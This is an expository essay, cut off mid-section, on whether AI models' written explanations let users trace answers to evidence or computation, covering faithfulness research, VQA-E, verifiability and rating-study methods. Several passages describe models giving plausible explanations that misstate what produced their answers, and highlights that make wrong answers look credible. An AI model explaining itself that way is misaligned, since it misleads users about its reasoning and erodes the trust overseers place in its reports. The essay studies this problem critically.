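# Do Textual Explanations Make AI Answers Traceable? User Studies and Tests of Faithfulness

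## What a textual explanation is and what a user might trace with it

A textual explanation, also called a rationale or justification, is text that an AI model produces to explain why it gave its answer. These models are mostly language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Answers can also be explained in other ways, such as by highlighting the input words that mattered most, but most chatbot users see textual explanations. According to Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), users want to know how a model derived its answer so that they can decide whether to rely on it. Whether a textual explanation can tell them this depends on when the model wrote it and what they want to trace.

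### The kinds of text that accompany an answer

| Kind of text | When it appears relative to the answer |
|---|---|
| Rationale alongside the answer | In the same response, just before or just after the answer |
| Post-hoc explanation | After the answer has been fixed, sometimes from a second model |
| Chain of thought | Before the answer |
| Summary of a chain of thought | During or after the reasoning it condenses, and usually shown before the answer |
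| Explanation with citations | Before, with or after the answer, depending on when the system looks up its sources |

The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each new piece of text depends on what is already there. Let $x$ be the question with any image, $y$ the answer and $z$ the explanation. Sun writes the two possible orders as pairs of probability distributions, where the bar means "given". If the answer comes first:

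$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y)$$

If the explanation comes first:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

In the answer-first order, $z$ does not appear in the distribution that yields $y$, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer. It may still be a true account of what produced the answer, just as a driver can truthfully say afterwards why she braked. In the explanation-first order, the explanation can influence the answer, but the formula does not guarantee this, since $p(y \mid x, z)$ may hardly change when $z$ changes.

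The effect of the order of answer and explanation varies a good deal. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same instructions twice, changing only whether the answer or the explanation came first. One task was to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On the contradiction cases, Qwen2.5-VL without extra training scored 79.2 out of 100 when it wrote the rationale first and 52.1 when it answered first, and the two orders gave the same verdict in only 58.1% of cases. On easy questions that call for everyday knowledge, the two orders agreed 91.5% of the time. So the rationale, or at least the act of writing something first, changed some answers.

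Agreement between the two orders seems to be weaker evidence that explanations reflect the model's reasoning than Liang and colleagues take it to be. On one image-matching task, the other model, LLaVA-1.5, made the same choice in 98.7% of cases and was right in 0.8% of them, apparently because it kept picking the first image whatever the caption.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. People first used it to get better answers, and only later as an explanation. Users of commercial models rarely see it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation from late 2026, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models it is off by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning text from its API and returns a summary only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking*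 describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the raw text. A reader of such a summary therefore can't be sure that it matches the chain of thought, or that the chain of thought matches whatever produced the answer.

An explanation with citations points the reader to documents, passages or web pages. These sources may have shaped the answer if the system searched first and wrote from what it found, but they cannot have if it attached the links to a finished answer. Citations produced in these two ways can look identical on the screen.

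### Evidence, argument and computation

In an invented example, someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of a shopfront and asks, "Is the shop open?" The model replies, "Yes, the sign in the window says open."

The user may want to trace the evidence for the answer. Here that is easy only because she has the photograph and can find the sign in the window. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) deals with people who do not have access to the picture, such as blind and low-vision users of an AI assistant, who have to take the model's description of the scene on trust. Someone with access can compare the picture with the explanation, which can expose an invented detail or an omission, such as a clock on the wall that an explanation about the time of day leaves out.

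She may also want to follow the steps of the argument. The sign says open, and shopkeepers generally turn the sign round when they close, so the shop is probably open. This is a reasonable everyday inference, and she can see where it might fail (the owner may have forgotten to turn the sign last night). She can judge it from what she knows about shops, without knowing anything about the model.

She may also want to trace the computation inside the model that produced the word "yes", but the reply gives her very little information about it. The model may have read the sign, or it may have said yes because most questions of the form "Is the shop open?" in its training data had that answer, and then added a sentence that fitted the picture. The "yes" comes first in the reply, so the clause about the sign cannot have caused it, although a hidden chain of thought might have mentioned the sign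 earlier. To learn something she couldn't get from rereading the reply, she could show the model the same shopfront with the sign turned to "closed". If the model still answers yes, the sign did not determine its answer.

Engineers and lawyers often use "traceability" in a different sense, to mean keeping records that let someone reconstruct how a system was built and what it did.

Researchers have suspected models of answering from training habits since at least 2016. Early models for visual question answering (the task of answering questions about pictures) overwhelmingly replied "yes" to questions that began "is the", according to *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017). This worked well on the standard dataset of the time. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) cites a calculation that answering "yes" to every question starting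 "Do you see a" would have scored 87% without looking at an image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) rebuilt the dataset so that each question came with two similar pictures and two different answers, and every model tested did significantly worse on it.

Those systems are long obsolete, but small current models still show a version of the problem. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a blank in a caption, first without the picture and then with it. In their example, "Some women are playing __ on the beach", the words suggest volleyball, but the picture shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. They selected the cases where a model gave a wrong answer based on the words and repeated it when given the picture. In those cases, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, still answered correctly 92.9% of the time when asked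 directly whether the correct thing (soccer, in the example) was in the picture. It rejected the misleading alternative ("Are the women playing volleyball?") only 16.1% of the time. A model can thus answer a direct question about the evidence correctly and still fill in the blank based on the wording. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites other analyses that found models containing usable visual information that they did not use.

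Fang and colleagues studied wrong answers from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so their results do not show how often a large model would behave this way about a shop. They do show that the invented shop case is realistic. That case is also harder to catch than any they studied, because the answer is right and the sign really is there.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

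The standard vocabulary for this problem comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about how researchers should evaluate explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Sun adds utility, or usefulness, which is whether the explanation helps the reader achieve some goal, such as deciding whether to walk to the shop or whether to trust the model about the next photograph.

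The shop example shows that an explanation can be plausible, faithful or useful without being the other two. Suppose the user cannot see the photograph, and the model would have answered yes and mentioned an open sign whatever was in the window. Its explanation is plausible, but it misstates the cause and doesn't help her tell a true answer from a false one. Now suppose she receives a printout of every arithmetic operation that led to "yes". The printout is entirely faithful, but it will neither convince her nor be of use to her before the shop closes. An explanation can also be useful without being plausible or faithful. Suppose the model replies, "Yes, the cat in the window is awake", and the cat played no part in the computation. Nobody will find the reason convincing, but when the user looks for the cat in the window, she sees the open sign and can check the answer.

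Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also give a reason to expect such explanations from generated text. A component trained to write explanations from human-written examples learns to produce what people would say, and nothing in that training ties the text to the model's decision.

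They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, whatever raters are asked. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this. Participants saw answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to hard examination problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and rated whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The highest-rated text was a post-hoc argument for the answer, written by a different model. It received 83.0% favourable ratings, compared with 56.5% for R1's own chain of thought. Only 25 people saw each kind of text,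 and the chain of thought may itself be unfaithful, so the comparison does not show which text describes R1's reasoning more accurately.

Measuring how well people perform with an explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. The same will happen whenever better-looking explanations tend to accompany correct answers.

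Any readable account of a model's answer leaves out most of the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and expect that strict faithfulness will never be found. They ask for a graded measure that could show when an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. In the shop example, a sentence that leaves out millions of operations would be faithful enough, provided the sign really decided the answer.

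### Which studies can test which kind of tracing

An older scheme sorts the possible studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users to work on a real task, for instance doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. The comparison to beat is how much an explanation from another person would have helped them.
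- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose some formal property as a stand-in for quality and measure that.

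Tests become much more expensive as they get closer to the real task. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, notes that research on language rarely uses application-grounded tests. The survey also departs from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who devised the scheme, by treating the tests without people as the ones that check whether an explanation reflects the model. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, these tests measured a formal property, which could be something like a model's sparsity, and were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated that property. Validating with people first suits measures of usefulness, but not measures of faithfulness if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot recognise it. Sun points out that there is also no directly observable record of a model's reasoning to validate the measures against.

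Studies with people, on real or simplified tasks, are a natural way to test whether users can trace an answer to its evidence, provided that the participants have access to the source. A researcher can give them the photograph and the reply, sometimes with a false claim about the sign, and count how often they notice the error. A program could check whether the sign is in the picture, but not whether a user would find it. Researchers can test whether users can check the argument in much the same way, by asking participants to look for the faulty step. In mathematics or formal logic, software can check the steps as well. Neither kind of study requires access to the model's internals or provides any information about them.

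Testing a claim about the model's computation requires an experiment on the model itself, in which the researcher changes the input, the written reasoning or the internal state and observes the effect on the answer. User ratings cannot replace this experiment, however many people give them. Studies in which readers predict the model's outputs come closer, since they compare readers' expectations with the model's behaviour, but a reader can predict well from a wrong account of the cause. Users also need to understand the explanation. A printout of the model's arithmetic would pass every test of faithfulness, but users could not follow it. To show that users can trace an answer to the computation behind it, researchers would need experiments on the model to establish that the explanation is accurate and studies with people to establish that readers understand it.

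## The argument that explanations matter as much as answers

In *VQA-E*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2018) argue that when a system answers questions about pictures, an explanation is worth at least as much to the user as the answer, because it makes question answering "more understandable and traceable". They also built a large dataset of explanations, trained a model on it and asked people to rate the results. Their model is long obsolete, but the argument applies to any system that prints a reason next to its answer.

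### Text instead of attention maps

In 2018 researchers often explained an answer about a picture with an attention map, an overlay that shows which parts of the image the model weighted most heavily. The map links the answer back to the picture, but Li and colleagues object that it shows only where the important regions are, not what the model extracted from them. A model can weight the right region and still give the wrong answer. Such systems might also serve people who cannot see the picture, and those people cannot use the map either.

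In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the name of a hotel. The name alone doesn't show where in the picture it comes from, but the explanation does. In another, the question contains the vague word "anything", and the explanation names a specific object, a "madonna shirt". Li and colleagues add that such details give the user something to follow up in conversation. That is useful, but only the hotel example is about tracing, specifically tracing an answer to its evidence.

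### Making explanations out of captions

Li and colleagues generated the dataset's explanations with a program that combined captions, questions and answers from VQA v2. This public collection contains 658,111 questions with answers, and every picture in it has five captions. People had written those captions without considering the questions.

Suppose the question is "What sport is the man playing?", the answer is "tennis", and one of the captions reads "A man in white swings a racket" (the example is invented). The program first looks for the caption closest to the question and answer. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses have similar vectors, and scores any two words from 0 to 1 by the angle between their vectors:

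$$s(w_i,w_j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{w_i^{\top}w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}\right)$$

For each of the $T_q$ words in the question $Q$, it finds the most similar word in the caption $C$, and then it averages these best matches:

$$S(Q,C)=\frac{1}{T_q}\sum_{w_i\in Q}\max_{w_j\in C}s(w_i,w_j)$$

It does the same for the answer $A$ and takes the mean of the two scores, so a one-word answer counts for as much as the whole question:

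$$S(\langle Q,A\rangle,C)=\frac{1}{2}\big(S(Q,C)+S(A,C)\big)$$

Simple rules then turn the question and answer into a statement, "The man is playing tennis". A parser turns the statement and the chosen caption into grammatical trees. The program aligns the trees at a shared part (here "man") and attaches the statement's branch to the caption's tree, which would give something like "A man in white playing tennis swings a racket". After a grammar check, the program scores the new sentence against the question and answer with the same formula and drops it if it scores below 0.6. Li and colleagues picked that threshold after looking at examples, and the distribution of scores had a clear dip there.

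This left 269,786 explanations, for 41% of the questions. The yield was 90% for questions beginning "what sport is" and 87% for "what room is", but only 4% for "do you" and 5% for "can you". Li and colleagues attribute the low figures to questions that call for feelings, common sense or reasoning about behaviour, which captions rarely cover. The method therefore works best on the questions that arguably least need explaining, since most sighted people can tell a kitchen from a bathroom.

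### One representation, two outputs

The best version of the model turns the picture into 36 vectors, one for each region that an object detector picks out, and turns the question into another vector. It weights the region vectors according to the question, adds them up and combines the result with the question vector to give a single vector $h$. One branch of the model uses $h$ to score 3,129 candidate answers, while a separate branch uses it to write the explanation word by word. Training minimises the sum of the two branches' errors.

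With $x$ for the question and picture, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the explanation, as before:

$$h=f(x),\qquad y=g(h),\qquad z\sim p(z\mid h)$$

So the model generates its answer and its explanation separately, without using either to produce the other. An engineer could delete the explanation branch after training, and every answer would stay the same. The explanation branch doesn't receive the answer it is supposed to justify, so the model can answer "yes" and give an explanation that implies "no".

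Both branches use the same weighted regions of the picture, so the explanation is at least partly connected to whatever produced the answer. But $h$ has to hold everything either branch needs, and the two branches may use different parts of it.

### What the raters scored

To check the quality of the dataset, Li and colleagues showed people four texts for each of 2,000 questions: the dataset's synthesized explanation, an explanation generated by the trained model, the caption most similar to the question and answer, and a random caption. The raters saw all four together in shuffled order, without knowing which was which, and graded each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on four qualities. These included whether the text was correct (true of the picture), relevant (users should be able to infer the answer from it) and complementary (it added useful detail to the short answer).

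| Quality | Synthesized explanation | Model's own explanation | Most similar caption | Random caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.89 | 3.89 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Correct | 4.78 | 3.67 | 4.91 | 4.92 |
| Relevant | 4.23 | 3.24 | 2.72 | 1.91 |
| Complementary | 4.14 | 3.11 | 2.87 | 2.12 |

The captions were already fluent and correct because people had written them, but even the most similar caption scored only 2.72 for relevance. The main difference in the synthesized explanation is usually that the program has merged the question and the correct answer into that caption, and relevance rises to 4.23. Because "relevant" meant that a reader could infer the answer, putting the answer into the sentence almost guaranteed this result, a problem researchers call label leakage.

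A user would see the model's own explanations, and these did much worse. Their relevance and complementary scores were just above 3, which the scale defines as "barely acceptable", and they were less often true of the picture than a caption picked at random. They beat the most similar caption on relevance, by 3.24 to 2.72. But Li and colleagues don't report how many raters there were or how closely they agreed, so it is hard to know how reliable that gap is, even leaving aside the general problems of rating scales. The averages also combine explanations of right and wrong answers.

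Raters in the study graded sentences. Those who judged correctness had to compare the text with the picture, which is part of what a user would do to trace an answer to its evidence. But no rater had to use a sentence to find the evidence for an answer or to decide whether the answer was right. The study was a reasonable check on whether the program produced sensible sentences, and Li and colleagues present it as one. They make the claim about traceability in their motivation, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

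### More accurate answers

Training on explanations improved the model's answers. The table breaks down accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set, which the model had not trained on, by what the explanation branch learned to write.

| Training text for the explanation branch | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (answers only) | 61.78% |
| Synthesized explanations | 63.51% |
| Most similar caption, without the merged answer | 62.18% |
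| A different caption of the same picture, chosen at random | 58.74% |

Li and colleagues think the explanations make models less likely to guess from the question alone. If the wording suggests the answer, a model can reduce its training error without using the picture, and having to write about the picture prevents this. In support, they note that the gain was larger in models that can weight particular regions of the image (1.73 points in the best version) than in one that receives the image as a single vector (0.66 points). They take the drop with random captions as evidence that the benefit comes from explaining the answer, since those models also learned to describe the picture but got worse.

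However, the most similar captions alone account for only 0.40 of the 1.73 points, and the rest appeared after the program merged in the question and answer. The improvement may come from learning to justify an answer, or simply from seeing the correct answer twice, once as a label and once in a sentence.

In either case, the gain in accuracy does not make answers more traceable. Users get the more accurate answers even if they never see an explanation, and fewer errors do not make the remaining ones easier to spot. Li and colleagues used attention maps to try to show why the answers had improved. These maps show which parts of a picture the model weighted most, which the generated sentences could not have shown. In one picture, the model trained with explanations put most weight on a person's hand and answered "Feeding giraffe", while the model trained without them put most weight on the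 giraffe and answered "Standing".

### The premises behind the claim

Li and colleagues do not set out their argument step by step, but it seems to need these premises:

1. A user who has only the answer cannot check it.
2. The explanation mentions the evidence for the answer.
3. The model used that evidence to reach the answer.

Users can trace an answer to its evidence if they can find the evidence that the explanation mentions and see that it supports the answer, even if the model did not use it. But Li and colleagues write that explanations make the "question answering process" traceable, which sounds like a claim about the computation, and that claim requires the model to have used the evidence. To conclude that explanations are as important as answers, they would also have to show that tracing an answer is worth as much as getting a right one, though a traveller who asks for the name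 of a hotel and gets the correct one without a reason has what she asked for.

Whether people can check a bare answer depends on the question. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 undergraduates language-model answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them with the model's justification. The students correctly judged whether an answer was right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the justification. Each figure comes from only about 150 judgements, so the difference may be due to chance. But the students could clearly check bare answers, presumably by working through the problems themselves.

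Nobody can work out an unfamiliar fact in this way. On factual questions, Zhu and colleagues found consistent improvement only after a stronger model checked each claim in a justification and flagged the doubtful ones. The raters in that part of the research were other language models, so the result is weaker evidence about people.

The premise that bare answers are uncheckable fits blind users best, because a sighted user can often check an answer about a photograph by looking at it. A screen reader can read a blind user the explanation that the hotel's name is on the sign above the door, whereas it could not convey an attention map. But she has to take that explanation on trust, as she does the answer. The argument from access therefore shows that text reaches more people than attention maps do, but not that those people can use it to trace an answer.

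The argument assumes that the explanation mentions the evidence, which is true of some of the VQA-E examples. In one, the model answered "yes" and described a kitchen with a fridge, a sink and cabinets. The argument also requires users to act on what the text mentions. In Sun's experiment on checking claims with an AI system's help, some participants said they compared the explanations with the evidence to catch the system's errors. But eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that participants who received explanations of an AI system's recommendations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. The researchers concluded that reading the explanation had replaced independent checking, although it did not significantly change how often people accepted the recommendations.

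VQA-E offers the least support for the premise that the model used the evidence. Its training texts came from captions and correct answers, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to explanations learned from human-written examples applies here too. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the explanations language models write on request do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. This seems right as a warning against taking such explanations at face value, but it goes too far as a universal claim, because a model that writes its reasons before its answer may use them to produce that answer.

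### Explanations as a way of checking

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue instead that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the model's answer is correct. Their standard of success is "complementary performance", where the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

In Fok and Weld's main example, a user asks whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and the software answers "yes" and draws one. Searching a maze takes a long time, but following a drawn path is quick, so the user can easily confirm a correct "yes". Many other problems in computer science also take much longer to solve than to check. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the user knows that the drawing is wrong, but the answer could still be "yes" because there may be another way out. If she instead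 asks which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them isn't enough to confirm the answer, and Fok and Weld conjecture that she would need the shortest path to each.

The same form of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. If a user asks where Einstein was born, a system can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted article that confirms the answer. But when the user asks whether a film review is positive, the system might wrongly answer "positive" and highlight the praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words make the wrong answer believable, so they falsely reassure the user. When a system gives a bad reason for a right answer, the user may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself.

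Verification can make even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who names the object in a picture correctly 80% of the time, assisted by a model that manages 10%, but whose explanations let her recognise every correct answer. She accepts those and does the rest herself:

$$0.10+0.90\times 0.80=0.82$$

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 experimental tasks from studies published up to 2023. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and those three also showed it when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. Written rationales appear in both groups. They helped with trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia, but not with predicting stock prices or with reading comprehension on long documents. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld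 classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so knowing which tasks had succeeded may have influenced their classification.

On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. People often reach a solution by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification is good enough if it lets someone else confirm the solution. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model can do, and they set aside uses such as debugging and auditing. Their argument therefore supports tracing an answer to its evidence but does not cover tracing it to the model's computation.

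The best reply is that an explanation can improve a decision without showing whether the answer is correct. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this in terms of the value of information. Let $R_\varnothing$ be the best average score that a perfectly rational person could achieve knowing only how often each outcome occurs. Let $R_Z$ be the best score for someone who sees only the explanation, and $R_X$ the best score for someone who sees the case itself, such as the full text of the review. Then:

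$$R_X-R_\varnothing=(R_Z-R_\varnothing)+(R_X-R_Z)$$

The difference $R_Z-R_\varnothing$ is how much the explanation alone reveals about the right answer, which Guo and colleagues equate with verifiability. The difference $R_X-R_Z$ is how much a reader could still learn from the case. They argue that an explanation can help her learn this too, for instance by indicating that the model is unreliable, so that she relies more on her own knowledge.

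Equating the two seems unfair to Fok and Weld. A path drawn through a maze helps because the user can compare it with the walls, and it reveals little to someone who can't see them. Pointing the reader to the right part of the case is already a form of verification in Fok and Weld's sense. The point about unreliability is harder to answer, because a warning that the model often fails on similar cases may lead to a better decision without verifying anything.

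Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7, even though random highlights cannot verify an answer. This is not a counterexample, because people improved only on their own accuracy without highlights, and the experiment did not produce complementary performance. Fok and Weld include the original experiment among those where the software was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores.

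*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence for the reply. In the study, 26 people guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what job a short biography described. Some explanations showed the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. Copying the true answer of the most similar case would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time, so participants could not verify much with these examples. Those who saw them still outperformed both the model and their own unaided work, partly because the examples helped them recognise when a prediction was unreliable. Explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed to the prediction increased over-reliance. The sample was small, most participants had experience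 with machine learning, and none of the explanations was a written rationale.

A written explanation could give the same kind of signal. Suppose a blind user asks whether a shop is open, and a model like the one in VQA-E answers "yes" and adds "a shop with its shutters down". She can't check the shutters, and the model didn't use the sentence to produce its answer, but the mismatch gives her a reason to ask someone else. Li and colleagues don't report how often their model's answers and explanations disagreed, or whether its answers were less accurate when they did.

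## Rating studies of explanation quality

In a rating study, people read explanations and judge how good they are, as the VQA-E raters did. Such studies are fairly cheap. For *e-ViL*, a benchmark for explanations of answers about pictures, Kayser and colleagues (2021) spent $108 to $117 on human ratings of one model's explanations on one dataset. Software can also score an explanation by comparing it with a human-written one, but two good explanations of the same answer may share few words. For example, a girl's big smile and the goal her team has just scored could each explain the answer that she is happy. The best of ten automatic measures had a correlation of only 0.29 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean both ranked the explanations identically.

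### Choosing the qualities and the wording

Kayser and colleagues asked raters one main question: "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" Raters answered "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They also ticked any shortcomings, such as a false description of the picture, too little justification, or nonsense like "a man cannot be a man".

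Other researchers ask raters to judge several qualities separately. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) studied explanations by GPT-3, then a leading language model and now long obsolete. Some explained answers to everyday-knowledge questions, and others explained whether one sentence follows from another. Raters first saw an explanation alone and judged whether it was factual and grammatical. They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added anything new, whether the new information helped justify the answer, whether there was enough of it, and whether the explanation was acceptable overall.

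Raters were asked about new information because some explanations in early trials merely restated the question with the answer filled in. Kayser and colleagues told their raters not to accept such restatements. In VQA-E, by contrast, such restatements earned higher relevance ratings. Kayser and colleagues report that when other researchers later asked whether that dataset's synthesized explanations supported the answer, the figure was only 66.5%.

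Raters can also judge a whole system after using it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for this purpose. Users say how strongly they agree, from 1 to 5, with eight statements about an explanation of how the system works:

- They understand from it how the system works.
- It is satisfying.
- It has sufficient detail.
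- It seems complete.
- It tells them how to use the system.
- It is useful to their goals.
- It shows them how accurate the system is.
- It lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. This feeling can be wrong. Users who agree that an explanation shows them when to trust the system may still trust it at the wrong times, and the satisfaction scale cannot detect this.

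The evidence that the scale works is also thin. At a research meeting, 35 people, mostly computer scientists and other researchers, judged which statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The maximum total on the published scale is 40, so either the volunteers used a different version or one of the numbers is wrong. Evidence for the System Causability Scale, a ten-item alternative, is similarly limited. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), it comes from one small pilot study in medicine.

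When people rate several qualities of an explanation, their ratings may not be independent. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations of what would have to change for a system to give a different output. Across 30 scenarios, most of the ratings were positively correlated, including those for completeness, consistency and trust. Perhaps explanations that are good in one way tend to be good in others, but raters may also form one overall impression and repeat it for each quality.

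### Scores and comparisons

Researchers can have raters score each explanation separately or choose between two. Scores show whether an explanation is any good, but people use scales differently, and a rater who has just read several bad explanations may be generous to the next. Choosing between two explanations avoids most of these problems, but the preferred one may still be poor. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore let raters answer that the two were equally good or equally bad.

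The raters compared GPT-3's explanations with ones that crowd workers had written for three public datasets. CoS-E and ECQA contain explanations of answers to everyday-knowledge questions, and e-SNLI contains explanations of judgements about pairs of sentences. Three people judged each of the 250 comparisons per dataset.

| Dataset | Preferred GPT-3 | Tie | Preferred the crowd worker |
|---|---|---|---|
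| CoS-E | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 40.7% | 9.7% | 49.6% |

GPT-3 did this well only when the prompt included example explanations written by the researchers. When crowd workers had written the examples, raters preferred GPT-3's explanations in 44.8%, 34.4% and 24.8% of cases. So the study partly compared crowd workers with a model imitating careful researchers.

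The two methods can also give different results for the same texts. GPT-3 and ECQA did about equally well in the direct comparison. But when raters scored explanations separately, on a scale where 1 means everyone found the text acceptable and −1 means nobody did, GPT-3 averaged 0.5 and ECQA 0.1. One possible reason is that raters in the direct comparison were told to ignore small grammar mistakes, and ECQA's explanations had many grammatical errors.

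Results also depend on how the ratings are combined. All three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations of answers to everyday-knowledge questions, while at least two accepted 77.9%.

### What raters know

Raters who know that a machine wrote a text may judge it differently, so researchers usually hide the source and shuffle the order. Kayser and colleagues showed raters a model's explanation and a human-written one for each answer, without saying which was which, and had them score each one rather than compare the two. The human explanation gave all raters a similar standard, whichever model they were rating. The instructions also recommended that raters think of their own explanation before reading the two and judge both against it. This probably makes scores more consistent, but raters are then measuring how close the text comes to a person's reasons.

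A harder choice is whether to tell raters the correct answer. In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. They therefore gave GPT-3 the correct answer to explain, showed raters that answer and told them to treat it as correct even if they disagreed. They also hid the other options. This may have been unfair to ECQA, whose explanations also cover why the other options are wrong, because raters could not see those options.

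Kayser and colleagues had raters answer the question themselves first, and discarded their ratings if they got it wrong. They also used only explanations of answers that the model had got right. For a model's overall score, they multiplied its average explanation score by its score on the questions themselves, which is the same as giving every explanation of a wrong answer zero:

$$S_{\text{overall}} = S_{\text{task}} \times S_{\text{explanation}}$$

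This rule stops a model from getting a high score by explaining a few easy answers well. But users most need protection from convincing explanations of wrong answers, and the rule scores these the same as obviously bad explanations.

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the answers to the everyday-knowledge questions and had it write explanations for them. None of the explanations could therefore be a true account of how GPT-3 had reached the answer. When GPT-3 had to answer the questions itself, it got only 50.8% right, so for almost half of them it had explained an answer that it would not have given. Raters found these explanations just as acceptable as the others, with an average of 0.5 for both, but thought they supported the answer less well (0.3 against 0.7). Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use.

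### Agreement between raters

If raters disagree about most explanations, an average score gives little information about any one of them. The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict, but this can be high by chance. Two raters who accept nearly every explanation will agree most of the time, even if they don't read the explanations.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected if each rater gave the same proportion of each verdict but distributed them at random:

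$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two raters each judge the same 100 explanations:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 90 | 4 |
| A rejects | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 explanations, so $p_o=0.92$. Each accepts 94% and rejects 6%, so by chance they would agree on

$$p_e=0.94\times0.94+0.06\times0.06=0.887$$

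and therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.92-0.887}{1-0.887}\approx0.29$$

If both raters had instead accepted the same 46 explanations and rejected the same 46, again with eight disagreements, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. The raters in the first case may be just as careful, but they had very few bad explanations to find and agreed on only two of the ten that either of them rejected. There is therefore little evidence that they can recognise a bad explanation.

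In its basic form, Cohen's kappa requires two raters who both judge every item and choose from categories with no order. Many rating studies don't fit this description. Thirteen people shared the work of rating GPT-3's explanations of everyday-knowledge answers, for example, with three for each explanation. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with ordered or numerical scales:

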